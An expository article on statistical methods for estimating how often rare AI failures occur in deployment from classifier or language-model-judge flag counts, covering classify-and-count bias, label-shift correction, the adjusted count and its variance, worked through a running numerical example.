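# Estimating how often rare failures occur in deployment from classifier counts

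## Counting classifier flags and why the count is wrong

The failure rate of a deployed AI system is the share of its outputs in real use that are harmful, or wrong in some other way its developer has defined. Developers can use this rate to judge whether a model is fit for release and whether a later fix worked. Estimating it is an example of prevalence estimation, a much older statistical problem that epidemiologists face whenever they screen a population with an imperfect test. Machine-learning researchers call this problem quantification.

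The failure rates in question are often small. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic at OpenAI and found one of them, which they call calculator hacking, at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000. Such rates matter when a model is heavily used. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) point out that events almost impossible to observe in testing will happen with non-negligible frequency once the public has the model.

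Suppose a system has produced 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are failures. The developer does not know this number and wants to estimate it.

The direct way to estimate the failure rate is to have people read a random sample. At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of 2,000 outputs would contain two failures on average, and roughly one such sample in seven would contain none. *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification* (Forman, 2005) estimates that measuring a rate of 4% to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence, requires about 1,500 labels. The same relative precision at a rate of 0.1% requires about 61,000. Labels are even scarcer when the judgement needs an expert. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed just over 1,800 responses, all from serious mental-health situations. A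 random sample of that size would contain only about two failures at the 0.1% rate. The experts also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

So developers use a classifier to read the outputs. A classifier here means any automatic detector of failures, including a language model prompted to judge outputs. In the study by Williams and colleagues, a GPT-5 grader assigned every label, and they warn that such measurement procedures "may be imperfect".

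Training a classifier requires examples of the failure, which are scarce when the failure is rare. *Learning to Quantify* (Esuli, Fabris and colleagues, 2023), a textbook, gives the case of a disease that affects one person in a million. One sick patient and 999,999 healthy ones would make a very poor training set, so practitioners include every sick patient they can find and leave out many of the healthy ones. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) describes the same difficulty with hate speech against a particular religious group, where random sampling cannot supply examples at reasonable cost. Data are enriched when failures are deliberately made more common in them than in deployment. Test sets are often enriched too. In one that accompanies *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of systems that supervise language models, 1,100 of the 1,400 samples (79%)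 are harmful. OpenAI chooses its test conversations because they are likely to provoke bad responses, and cautions that error rates on them do not represent average production traffic.

### From flags to a flag rate

Most classifiers give each output a score, and the developer flags any output that scores above a threshold they set. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also flags more non-failures. Once the threshold is fixed, the developer runs the classifier on a validation set, which is labelled data not used in training. In the running example, this set holds 500 failures and 2,000 non-failures. The classifier flags 450 of the failures and 10 of the non-failures, which gives the two error figures t and f in the table. We treat both as exact for now.

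| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | p | share of deployed outputs that are failures | 0.1% |
| True-positive rate (recall, sensitivity) | t | share of failures that the classifier flags | 90% |
| False-positive rate (one minus specificity) | f | share of non-failures that the classifier flags | 0.5% |
| Flag rate | q | share of all deployed outputs that the classifier flags | 0.59% |
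| Precision | – | share of flagged outputs that are failures | 15.3% |

The obvious estimate of the prevalence is the flag rate, which is the number of outputs the classifier flags divided by the total number of outputs. Researchers call this method classify-and-count. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as common practice when a language model does the judging.

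What the flag rate will be on average follows from the two ways a flag can arise. An output may be a failure, with probability p, and the classifier then flags it with probability t. Or it may be a non-failure, with probability 1 − p, and the classifier flags it anyway with probability f. Adding the two:

q = tp + f(1 − p)

Of the 1,000 failures, the classifier flags 900 and misses 100. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,000 non-failures, which is 4,995. The total is 5,895 flags, or 0.59% of all outputs, nearly six times the true rate. The classifier is good by ordinary standards, but there are 999 non-failures for every failure, so even a 0.5% false positive rate produces more false flags than correct ones. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

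Subtracting p from both sides gives the bias of classify-and-count:

q − p = f − (1 − t + f)p

Dividing this error by p gives the relative error, f/p − (1 − t + f). When failures are rare, the false-positive rate affects it much more than recall does. Missed failures can lower the count by at most a share 1 − t of the true number, here 10%, but f/p grows without limit as p shrinks. In the example, f/p is 5 and the count is 490% too high.

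Even a much better classifier can give a count that is far too high. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to the system that the image-sharing platform Pinterest uses to measure how much rule-breaking content its users view. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false, and with 90% recall the count is 90% too high. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts mainly to keep false positives down. It still publishes the uncorrected rate by default, but applies a correction once the false-positive rate exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured rate. In the running example, the false-positive rate f is 85% of the measured rate, so a developer following Pinterest's rule would correct the count before reporting it.

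There is one prevalence at which the raw count is right. Setting the bias to zero gives

p = f / (1 − t + f)

which is 0.005/0.105, or 4.76%, for the example classifier. In a million outputs at that prevalence there would be about 47,600 failures. The classifier would miss some 4,760 of them, and would flag the same number of non-failures, so the errors would cancel. Below 4.76% classify-and-count overstates the failure rate, and above it the count is too low. Kloos, Karch and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning*, derive the same crossing point, and so do Lee and colleagues, whose illustrative judge wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. Its count of correct answers is accurate only when 75% of them really are correct.

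Running the classifier on more deployment data does not reduce the bias, because the bias formula does not include the number of outputs. Kloos and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that looks for solar panels in satellite pictures and correctly classifies 98% of roofs with panels and 97% of roofs without. In a town of 1,000 houses, 100 of them with panels, it flags 125. In a city of 10,000 houses, 1,000 of them with panels, it flags 1,250. Both counts are 25% too high.

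More data shrinks the random scatter but doesn't remove the bias, so the wrong estimate looks more precise. Over a million outputs, the number of flags in the running example has a standard deviation of only about 71, against a bias of 4,895. A developer who computed a 95% confidence interval from the flags alone would report a failure rate between 0.58% and 0.60%, when the true rate is 0.1%.

Comparisons between two models are somewhat more reliable. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on choosing language-model judges, derives that if t and f are the same for both models, the constant part of the bias cancels, and the difference in flag rates equals the true difference in prevalence multiplied by t − f. That factor is 0.895 here, so flag rates only slightly understate absolute differences. They understate relative changes much more. A fix that eliminated all 1,000 failures would reduce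 the count from 5,895 flags to 5,000, a drop of only 15%.

### Label shift

All of this arithmetic took t and f from a validation set in which 20% of the items are failures and applied them to deployment, where 0.1% are. The assumption that permits the transfer is label shift, which part of the literature calls prior probability shift. In words: failures look the same in both places, non-failures look the same in both places, and only the proportion between them differs. In symbols, with x for an output and y for its label (failure or not):

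P_validation(x | y) = P_deployment(x | y), while P_validation(y) ≠ P_deployment(y)

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves that a fixed classifier's true positive rate t and false positive rate f carry over from the labeled data to deployment if the inputs x within each class have the same distribution in both. The classifier's decision depends on the label only through x, so it flags the same share of each class in both.

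Precision does not carry over, and neither does any other figure that mixes the two classes. One such figure is the F-measure, a standard score for classifiers that combines precision and recall (it is their harmonic mean). The same classifier, with the same t and f, gives these results:

| | Validation set | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 2,500 | 1,000,000 |
| Failures | 500 (20%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |
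| True flags | 450 | 900 |
| False flags | 10 | 4,995 |
| Flag rate | 18.4% | 0.59% |
| Precision | 97.8% | 15.3% |
| F-measure | 93.8% | 26.1% |

A developer who tested classify-and-count on the validation set would get an estimate of 18.4% when the true rate is 20%, and might reasonably think the method is good enough.

The usual alternative assumption is covariate shift, under which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of the label given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. Lipton and colleagues show how this assumption can fail, using a pneumonia detector whose only input is whether the patient coughs. During an epidemic, a cough becomes much stronger evidence of pneumonia, so P(y | x) rises, even though pneumonia causes coughs at the same rate as before. P(y | x) also changes in the example, where a flagged output is almost certainly a failure in the validation set but probably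 harmless in deployment.

Enriching a sample by label deliberately creates label shift. If a developer draws 500 outputs at random from all the failures and 2,000 at random from all the non-failures, each group is representative of its class, and only the 20% share of failures is artificial. Lipton and colleagues accordingly list training on unrepresentative class proportions among the situations that fit the label shift assumption. The assumption requires selection to depend only on the label, which is hard to achieve when failures are hard to find. Keyword searches, for instance, tend to favour one part of the target class, as Silcock and Löwe note, so the t that a developer measures on failures found this way may not hold for the rest.

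### Quantification as a task of its own

Esuli and colleagues credit George Forman, then at Hewlett-Packard Labs, with coining the term "quantification" for training a system to estimate how common a class is rather than to label each item. His examples were tasks where only the total matters, such as counting the news articles about terrorism each month. He observed that almost all research at the time drew training and test data from the same pool, so both had the same class mix and the counting problem went unnoticed.

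Forman trained a text classifier on 100 positive and 100 negative examples, and it reached an F-measure of nearly 90% in cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out parts of the training data). He then used it to count the positives in test sets with different shares of positives. The count was too high when positives were scarcer than in the training set, and too low when they were more common.

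A good classifier can give a bad count because its accuracy depends on the sum of false positives and false negatives, while the error in its count depends only on the difference between them. Esuli and colleagues compare a classifier that makes 10 errors of each type with one that makes 8 false positives and 10 false negatives. The second is the better classifier because it makes 18 errors rather than 20, but its count is two too low, while the first classifier's count is exactly right.

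Forman used 21 text-classification tasks to test whether more or better-balanced training data would correct the count, varying the proportion of positives in the training and test sets independently. Extra training data did not make classify-and-count converge on the truth, because the method is "always tuned for a specific percentage of positives". Matching the training mix to the test mix did not solve the problem either. On test sets with 20% positives, the count was most accurate when about 30% of the training examples were positive.

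Esuli and colleagues later trained nine classifiers on film reviews, with the share of positive reviews in the training data ranging from 10% to 90%, and applied each to samples whose true share ranged from zero to 100%. The estimates fell between the true share and the training share, often much closer to the training share. A developer whose training data contains a higher share of failures than deployment does would therefore tend to overestimate how often failures occur.

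Training on the natural mix tends to err in the opposite direction, toward undercounting. If 0.1% of cases are failures, a classifier can be 99.9% accurate by flagging nothing. Less extreme undercounting is common. Across 5,148 text test sets that Esuli and colleagues cite, a standard linear classifier made on average about one false flag for every nine members of the rarer class that it missed. The errors would cancel for a training set somewhere between the two mixes, but finding it requires knowing the deployment prevalence, which is the quantity being estimated. Forman calls balancing the errors at training time "ill-conceived" for this reason.

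The lowest rate of positives in his test sets was 5%, fifty times the rate in the running example, and he acknowledged that other methods might do better when positives are rare. One remedy he tested leaves the classifier unchanged and uses t and f to correct its count.

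## Correcting the count with known error rates

The developer can measure every quantity in the flag-rate equation, q = tp + f(1 − p), except the prevalence p. Collecting the terms in p turns the equation into q = f + (t − f)p, and solving it gives

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

This estimate of the prevalence is called the adjusted count. In the running example, it equals (0.005895 − 0.005) / (0.90 − 0.005) = 0.000895 / 0.895 = 0.1%, which is the true rate.

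If none of the million outputs were failures, the classifier would flag 5,000 of them. It flagged 5,895, an excess of 895. Each failure adds 0.895 flags to that excess on average, because a failure has a 90% chance of being flagged, compared with 0.5% for a non-failure. Dividing 895 by 0.895 gives an estimate of 1,000 failures.

The formula can also give impossible answers. If the classifier had flagged only 4,900 outputs, the adjusted count would be about −112 failures. Forman therefore limits the result to between zero and the total number of items. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, attributes such results to inaccurate estimates of the classifier's error rates or to a failure of the label shift assumption. Impossible answers are more likely when failures are rare, because the expected number of flags is then barely higher than the expected number of false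 positives.

### Origins of the formula

The formula first appeared in epidemiology. Tasche traces it to a 1966 paper by Gart and Buck, who modelled how the results of a screening test relate to those of a reference test. Rogan and Gladen gave the same adjustment in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they called the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of prevalence. Epidemiologists now call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

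Edwards, Zivich and colleagues work through a medical example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study put the test's true-positive rate at 94.1% and its false-positive rate at 3.1%. Correcting for these rates gave a prevalence of 2.4%. But the validation study had included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive, so its estimate of the false-positive rate was very rough. The standard error of the corrected prevalence was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate.

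In machine learning, Forman derived the formula in 2005 from a classifier's confusion matrix, the table of its correct and incorrect decisions for each class. He measured t and f by cross-validation on the training data. On test sets with 20% positives, the adjusted count converged on 20% as he added positive training examples, but the classify-and-count estimate never did. With only ten positive training examples, the adjusted count was too low, and adding negative examples made the estimate worse.

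Lipton and colleagues published a general version of this correction in 2018 and learned of its antecedents in epidemiology only after submitting the paper. The repetition is less surprising given that Chow (2022), in *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification*, found two groups working on nearly the same problem and largely unaware of each other. Researchers who say "label shift" mostly want to adapt a classifier to new conditions, while those who say "quantification" want the prevalence for its own sake.

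### Use with language-model judges

Lee and colleagues proposed the correction for language-model judges in 2025. They tested it on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The judge's raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. That width is tolerable for a win rate, but it is far too large for estimating a failure rate of 0.1%.

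Others have since adopted the formula. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes it among the methods for estimating a model's failure rate from a judge's labels. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs as similar or not similar. They measured its error rates on 164 labelled pairs. It misclassified three of the 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, giving an estimated false-positive rate of 3.2%. Whenever it classified less than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the researchers set the corrected share to zero.

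The main alternative to the adjusted count is prediction-powered inference, which adds the judge's average error on a labelled sample to the flag rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that it has a smaller variance than the adjusted count in large samples. Their proof assumes that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same population. Lee and colleagues simulated cases where they don't, holding the true accuracy at 50% in the test data and varying it from 25% to 75% in the labelled data. Prediction-powered inference became biased, but the adjusted count did not.

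Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled random sample from deployment, and an enriched validation set cannot replace it. In the running example's validation set, 20% of items are failures and the classifier flags 18.4%, an undercount of 1.6 percentage points. Adding that to the deployment flag rate of 0.59% gives an estimate of 2.19%, about 22 times the true prevalence.

The adjusted count is reliable only if t and f are the same in both places, so a judge's error rates measured on one model's answers may not be safe to reuse for another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a t − f of 0.38 for answers from the model Qwen 2.5, but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Since the formula divides by t − f, a small value magnifies the effect of any mismatch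 in the error rates. In the worst case Fiedler found, reusing error rates across the two models gave a confident estimate that the more accurate model was the less accurate one.

### Black-box shift estimation

The adjusted count handles two classes. A developer may want more, for instance if the classifier sorts failures into types and sometimes confuses them. Lipton and colleagues extend the correction to any number of classes with a method they call black-box shift estimation. The method is "black-box" because it uses only the classifier's predicted labels.

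The method starts from the joint confusion matrix C, which the developer computes on labelled data. The entry in row i and column j is the share of all labelled items that the classifier assigns to class i and that truly belong to class j. In the running example, each entry is a count from the validation set divided by 2,500:

| | Truly failures | Truly non-failures |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.180 | 0.004 |
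| Not flagged | 0.020 | 0.796 |

Next the developer runs the classifier on the deployed outputs, which need no labels, and records the share of outputs it assigns to each class. These shares form a vector μ, which in this example is (0.005895, 0.994105).

The unknowns are the weights w. The weight of a class is its share in deployment divided by its share in the labelled data. Multiplying a column of C by the weight of its class rescales that class to its deployment share. Under label shift the classifier treats the items within each class just as before, so the rescaled rows must add up to the shares observed in deployment:

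Cw = μ

Written out with w₁ for failures and w₀ for non-failures, this is

0.180 w₁ + 0.004 w₀ = 0.005895

0.020 w₁ + 0.796 w₀ = 0.994105

The solution is w₁ = 0.005 and w₀ = 1.24875. Failures are therefore 200 times rarer in deployment than in the validation set, and non-failures are about a quarter more common. The developer recovers the prevalence by multiplying the weight for failures by their share of the validation set, which gives 0.005 × 20% = 0.1%.

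That this matches the adjusted count is no accident. Let π be the share of failures in the labelled data. The first equation is then tπw₁ + f(1 − π)w₀ = q. Adding the two equations together gives πw₁ + (1 − π)w₀ = 1. Since πw₁ is the prevalence p, it follows that (1 − π)w₀ is 1 − p, and substituting both into the first equation gives

tp + f(1 − p) = q

which is the flag-rate equation again. The share π has dropped out, so with exact error rates the degree of enrichment makes no difference to the answer.

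Lipton and colleagues solve for weights so that they can retrain the classifier for deployment, counting each training example in proportion to the weight of its class. To make the weights safe for retraining, they set negative ones, which can arise for classes that are rare in deployment, to zero. If C is too close to being non-invertible, they set every weight to 1, in effect assuming that nothing has shifted. This is a cautious default for training a classifier, but someone using it to estimate prevalence would report the validation set's 20% as the failure rate.

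### Conditions and consistency

Black-box shift estimation requires three conditions. The first is label shift, and the second is that every class present in deployment also appears in the labelled data. A developer who tracks several types of failure needs labelled examples of each, since otherwise they cannot measure how the classifier handles the missing type.

The third condition is that C is invertible, so that Cw = μ has exactly one solution. With two classes, the determinant of C is π(1 − π)(t − f), so C is invertible whenever both classes are present and t differs from f. If t and f are equal, the flag rate is the same at every prevalence, so it can't be used to estimate prevalence. A classifier that does only slightly better than chance satisfies the condition, and so does one that does worse than chance, since Forman shows that reversing its decisions leads to the same formula.

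Lipton and colleagues prove that the method is consistent under these conditions, meaning that the estimated weights converge on the true ones as the labelled set and the deployment sample both grow. Tasche uses a related property, Fisher consistency. An estimator is Fisher consistent if it returns exactly the right value when applied to a whole population rather than a sample, for every population in a stated family. Here the family is every deployment that differs from the labelled data only by label shift.

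The derivation of the adjusted count also proves that it is Fisher consistent. Under label shift, the flag-rate equation holds exactly for any p, so solving it gives p. Classify-and-count is not Fisher consistent, since in the running example it gives 0.59% instead of p.

Tasche recommends using the property to rule out bad estimators. He rules out CDE-Iterate, which repeatedly retunes the classifier to its latest estimate of the class mix and then counts flags. In earlier experiments, it had performed as well as the adjusted count or better. He constructs a case of pure label shift in which it converges to the wrong prevalence, so no amount of data would make it reliable.

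Fisher consistency is only a weak recommendation, though, because it doesn't limit how large the error can be in a sample of a given size, and it depends on the chosen family. Tasche describes a broader kind of shift in which the distribution of outputs within each class may change, as long as the ratio of each output's probability among failures to its probability among non-failures stays the same. This could happen if borderline outputs became rarer in both classes. The classifier's t and f would then change, and Tasche shows by example that the adjusted count is no longer Fisher consistent.

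He also suggests testing whether label shift holds by running two different classifiers on the same outputs. Under label shift, every usable classifier must give the same prevalence after correction, so if the corrected counts differ by more than sampling error can explain, label shift is probably false.

### How large the error can be

With finite data, Lipton and colleagues bound the error in the estimated weights ŵ. Let n be the number of labelled items, m the number of deployed outputs, k the number of classes and σ the smallest singular value of C. With high probability,

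‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (K/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

where K is a constant and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The first term in the brackets comes from errors in C and the second from errors in μ. With a million deployed outputs the second term is small, so the labelled data set the limit.

The smallest singular value of C, σ, is the smallest factor by which C can change the length of a vector. Solving Cw = μ inverts C, so an error in μ can grow by a factor of up to 1/σ. In the running example σ is about 0.18, so the factor can reach about 5.6. A perfect classifier would have a σ of 0.2, the share of the rarer class in the validation set. As t approaches f, σ approaches zero and the bound grows without limit.

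Enriching the labelled data with failures helps because it increases σ. If failures made up only 0.1% of the labelled data, as they do in deployment, σ would be about 0.0009 for the same classifier. Lipton and colleagues therefore advise labelling equal numbers of each class when examples can be selected by class and the deployment mix is unknown.

The bound shows what the error depends on, but for rare failures it gives little information about the error's size. It applies only when n exceeds 80 log(n)/σ², which in the running example is about 25,000 labels, ten times as many as the developer has. Even with that many labels, using the constant from the proof, the bound allows an error of nearly 1.3 in the weights, while the weight for failures is 0.005.

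### Shrinking the weights

When labels are few, the estimated C may happen to be almost non-invertible, and the weights can then be arbitrarily wrong. To address this, Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, pull the weights toward 1, the value that means no shift.

They work with the shift θ = w − 1, which in the running example is −0.995 for failures and 0.249 for non-failures. Subtracting the predicted-class shares in the labelled data from those in deployment gives a vector b, and label shift implies that Cθ = b. Rather than solve this exactly, they choose the θ that minimises

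‖Cθ − b‖ + Δ‖θ‖

where Δ reflects how inaccurate the estimate of C might be. The second term penalises large shifts. They then apply only a part λ of the result, between 0 and 1, by setting the weights to 1 + λθ.

This approach has an error guarantee that doesn't require a minimum number of labels. In tests on two standard image collections, it outperformed black-box shift estimation in every setting, though a classifier trained without weights sometimes beat both. One experiment varied λ, using 1,000 labelled images of handwritten digits in which five of the ten digits were scarce. With very few unlabelled images from the new distribution, ignoring the shift gave the most accurate classifier. Between 10 and 500 images, a partial correction was best, and above 1,000, the full correction was best. The scarce digits were common in the new distribution, which is the opposite of the shift that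 a developer with enriched data faces.

For that developer, shrinkage is expensive. Multiplying the shrunken weight for failures by their share π of the validation set gives an estimated prevalence of

(1 − λ)π + λp

This is a weighted average of the validation share and the true prevalence. With π at 20% and p at 0.1%, a little shrinkage is enough to swamp the truth:

| λ | Estimated prevalence | Multiple of the true rate |
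|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.30% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2.09% | 21 |
| 0.5 | 10.05% | 101 |

Any λ below about 0.975 gives a worse estimate than the raw flag rate of 0.59%. λ would have to be at least 0.9995 to keep the bias within a tenth of the true rate.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues penalise the length of θ rather than its square because the square may shrink the estimate too much when the shift is large. Here, the penalised fit gives exactly the same answer as solving the equation as long as Δ is smaller than σ. With 2,500 labels, the typical sampling error in C is around 0.01, far below the σ of 0.18, so a Δ of about 0.01 would not change the estimate.

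The theory behind λ concerns the accuracy of a retrained classifier. Shrinkage adds (1 − λ)‖θ‖ to the bound on that classifier's error. In the running example, ‖θ‖ is 1.026, and it would be 1.031 if there were no failures, so the bound is nearly the same for a failure rate of 0.1% as for zero. This is reasonable for classification, where so few outputs barely affect overall accuracy, but the developer wants to measure the difference between those two rates.

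Their rule for choosing λ happens to avoid the problem when deployment data are plentiful, because it applies the full correction once the number of deployed outputs passes a threshold. In the running example, the threshold is about 37 if we ignore logarithmic factors, as they do. With a million outputs, the developer would set λ to 1 and get the ordinary adjusted count, with whatever error f still has from the validation set.

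## What happens to the corrected count when failures are very rare

The calculations so far have treated the classifier's error rates as exact. In practice the developer knows the false-positive rate f only from the validation set, where the classifier flagged 10 of 2,000 non-failures. Another sample of 2,000 might easily have produced 7 false flags, or 13. The developer would then have put a different f into the formula and got a different answer from the same 5,895 deployment flags:

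| False flags among 2,000 non-failures | Estimated f | Estimated failures per million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25% | 3,783 |
| 7 | 0.35% | 2,671 |
| 9 | 0.45% | 1,558 |
| 10 | 0.50% | 1,000 |
| 11 | 0.55% | 442 |
| 12 | 0.60% | −117 |
| 13 | 0.65% | −677 |
| 15 | 0.75% | −1,798 |

Each extra false flag lowers the estimate by about 560 failures, which is more than half the true number.

### The variance of the adjusted count

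The adjusted count combines three measured shares: q from N deployed outputs, f from n₀ labelled non-failures and t from n₁ labelled failures. Each share has the sampling variance of a proportion, which for q is q(1 − q)/N. The three samples are separate, so their errors are independent. The delta method then approximates the variance of the estimate as a sum of three terms, each of which is the variance of one share multiplied by the square of the estimate's sensitivity to that share.

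The sensitivities are the derivatives of (q − f)/(t − f):

- with respect to q: 1/(t − f)
- with respect to f: −(1 − p)/(t − f)
- with respect to t: −p/(t − f)

Squaring them and adding up gives

Var(p̂) ≈ [ q(1 − q)/N + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + p² t(1 − t)/n₁ ] / (t − f)²

where p̂ is the estimated prevalence. Rosin, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence*, derive this formula for surveys of Covid antibodies and credit the corresponding variance estimate to Rogan and Gladen. Lee and colleagues use it for language-model judges.

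An error in t matters only in proportion to p, because recall concerns only the failures, and there are few of them. An error in f applies to all 999,000 non-failures. In the running example the terms are very unequal:

| Source of error | Value of the term | Share of variance | Standard error from this source alone (failures per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment sampling | 5.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.24% | 86 |
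| False-positive rate f | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.76% | 1,760 |
| Recall t | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01% | 15 |
| All three | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% | 1,763 |

The standard error is about 0.18 percentage points, and the true rate is 0.1%.

More deployment data barely reduces the standard error. Lee and colleagues point out that running a judge costs so little that N can be made extremely large, leaving only the two validation terms. In the running example, an unlimited number of deployed outputs would lower the standard error from 0.1763 to 0.1761 percentage points.

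The 500 labelled failures add little precision either. If the developer put recall at 80% when it was really 90%, the estimate would rise from 1,000 failures to 1,126. One extra false flag in the validation set would change the estimate by more than four times that amount.

Some variance formulas leave out the uncertainty in t and f, which accounts for most of the error here. Kloos and colleagues give one that treats t and f as known and counts only the randomness of the deployment sample. With their formula, the standard error in the running example comes out at about 80 failures, which is 22 times too small.

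### A small denominator and a cancelling numerator

The formula can become unstable in two separate ways, and a developer who confuses them may try to fix the wrong thing.

One is a small denominator. Dividing by a t − f close to zero magnifies every error, as in Fiedler's tests, and this can happen at any prevalence. Chen and colleagues simulated judges with a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40%, at prevalences between 10% and 90%. The adjusted count's confidence intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of the best alternatives. They then used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, with about 40 to 50 human labels for each pair of models. The judges' t − f ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The win rate can only be between 0 and 1, and its 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on average.

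The running example does not have this problem. Its denominator is 0.895, so dividing by it raises the standard error by only 12%. Even if the classifier caught every failure, the standard error would still be 1,585 failures.

The trouble is in the numerator, which is 0.5895% minus 0.5%. When two nearly equal numbers are subtracted, the difference is small but the errors in both remain. Overestimating f by 10% cuts the numerator by 56%, and overestimating it by 18% removes it entirely. This gets worse as failures get rarer, even for a classifier that separates the two classes very well:

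| True prevalence | Standard error (percentage points) | Standard error relative to prevalence | Share of variance from f | Chance of a negative estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 | 2% | 52% | negligible |
| 1% | 0.18 | 18% | 99% | negligible |
| 0.1% | 0.18 | 176% | 99.8% | about 30% |
| 0.01% | 0.18 | 1,764% | 99.8% | about 43% |

At low prevalence the standard error levels off at √(f(1 − f)/n₀)/(t − f), which does not depend on p. A validation set that measures a 1% failure rate tolerably well can therefore be useless for a rate of 0.1%. A stricter threshold, more labelled non-failures or prior knowledge about f can each lower this limit.

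A real change in f distorts the corrected count as much as a sampling error of the same size. If the false-positive rate rose from 0.5% to 0.6% after validation, perhaps because users began asking about a new subject, the developer would count about 1,100 failures that did not exist. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate f on validation samples drawn from the same period and by the same sampling scheme as the content they are measuring.

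### Negative estimates

The corrected count is negative whenever the classifier flags a smaller share of deployed outputs than of the non-failures in the validation set. In the running example, this happens if the classifier falsely flags 12 or more of the 2,000 non-failures. The expected number is 10, and about 30% of validation sets of this size would have 12 or more. Recall doesn't affect the sign as long as t is larger than f.

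Rosin and colleagues encountered this in a survey of 2,973 patients without symptoms in North Carolina in spring 2020. The antibody test was positive for 24 of them, or 0.81%. In the validation study, it had been positive for three of 277 blood samples from before the pandemic, or 1.08%. The formula gives −0.28%, and the researchers reported 0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 1.00%. The estimate would have been 0.09% if two of the old samples had tested positive, and 0.45% if one had.

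The same thing happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026), an audit of four language models that recommend products and films. A failure here is a recommended title that does not exist in the catalogue, and the classifier is Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a film catalogue the raw failure rates were 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7%, and correction turned the first three negative. The published error figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged one of 40 genuine titles. That single error put the estimated f at 2.5%, above three of the four raw rates, and made the correction unusable. Ravikumar attributes the negative estimates to having only three invented film titles in the validation data, but those titles determine t, which cannot make an estimate negative.

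Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main result. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits set for a task, also leads with uncorrected figures, although its judge is known to flag too much. It reports the corrected figures as a sensitivity analysis.

Whether this is wise depends on the validation set. When failures are rare, the raw rate is too high by about f, and the corrected rate is typically wrong by about √(f/n₀) if t − f is close to 1. These errors are equal when n₀f is 1, meaning that the developer expects one false flag in the whole validation set. Ravikumar's film data were at about that point, so correction gave no improvement. In the running example, n₀f is 10. The raw count is wrong by 4,895 failures and the corrected count typically by 1,763, so correction reduces the error, but not enough to measure a rate of 0.1%.

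The raw rate still gives an upper bound on p. Since q = tp + f(1 − p) and the last term cannot be negative, p is at most q/t, which is 0.66% in the running example.

### Clipping to zero

Like Forman, most researchers replace a negative estimate with zero. This step, known as clipping or truncation, always moves the estimate closer to the truth. It also biases the average upward, because it shrinks the largest underestimates and leaves the overestimates unchanged. In the running example, the average over many validation sets is almost exactly 1,000 failures without clipping and about 1,330 with it.

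Rosin and colleagues found the same bias in simulations with 40 known positives, 250 known negatives and a survey of 2,500 people. The clipped estimates were too high on average when prevalence was 5% or less and the false-positive rate was 5% or more. When they did not clip the negative estimates, the bias was below 0.2 percentage points in every scenario.

The effect is largest for a system that never fails:

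| True failures per million | Chance of a reported zero | Average estimate after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 700 |
| 1,000 | about 30% | 1,330 |
| 2,000 | about 13% | 2,130 |
| 3,000 | about 5% | 3,040 |

A reported zero is therefore very weak evidence that failures are absent. A system with no failures is less than twice as likely to produce a zero as one with 1,000 failures per million, and a system with 3,000 per million would produce a zero with one validation set in twenty.

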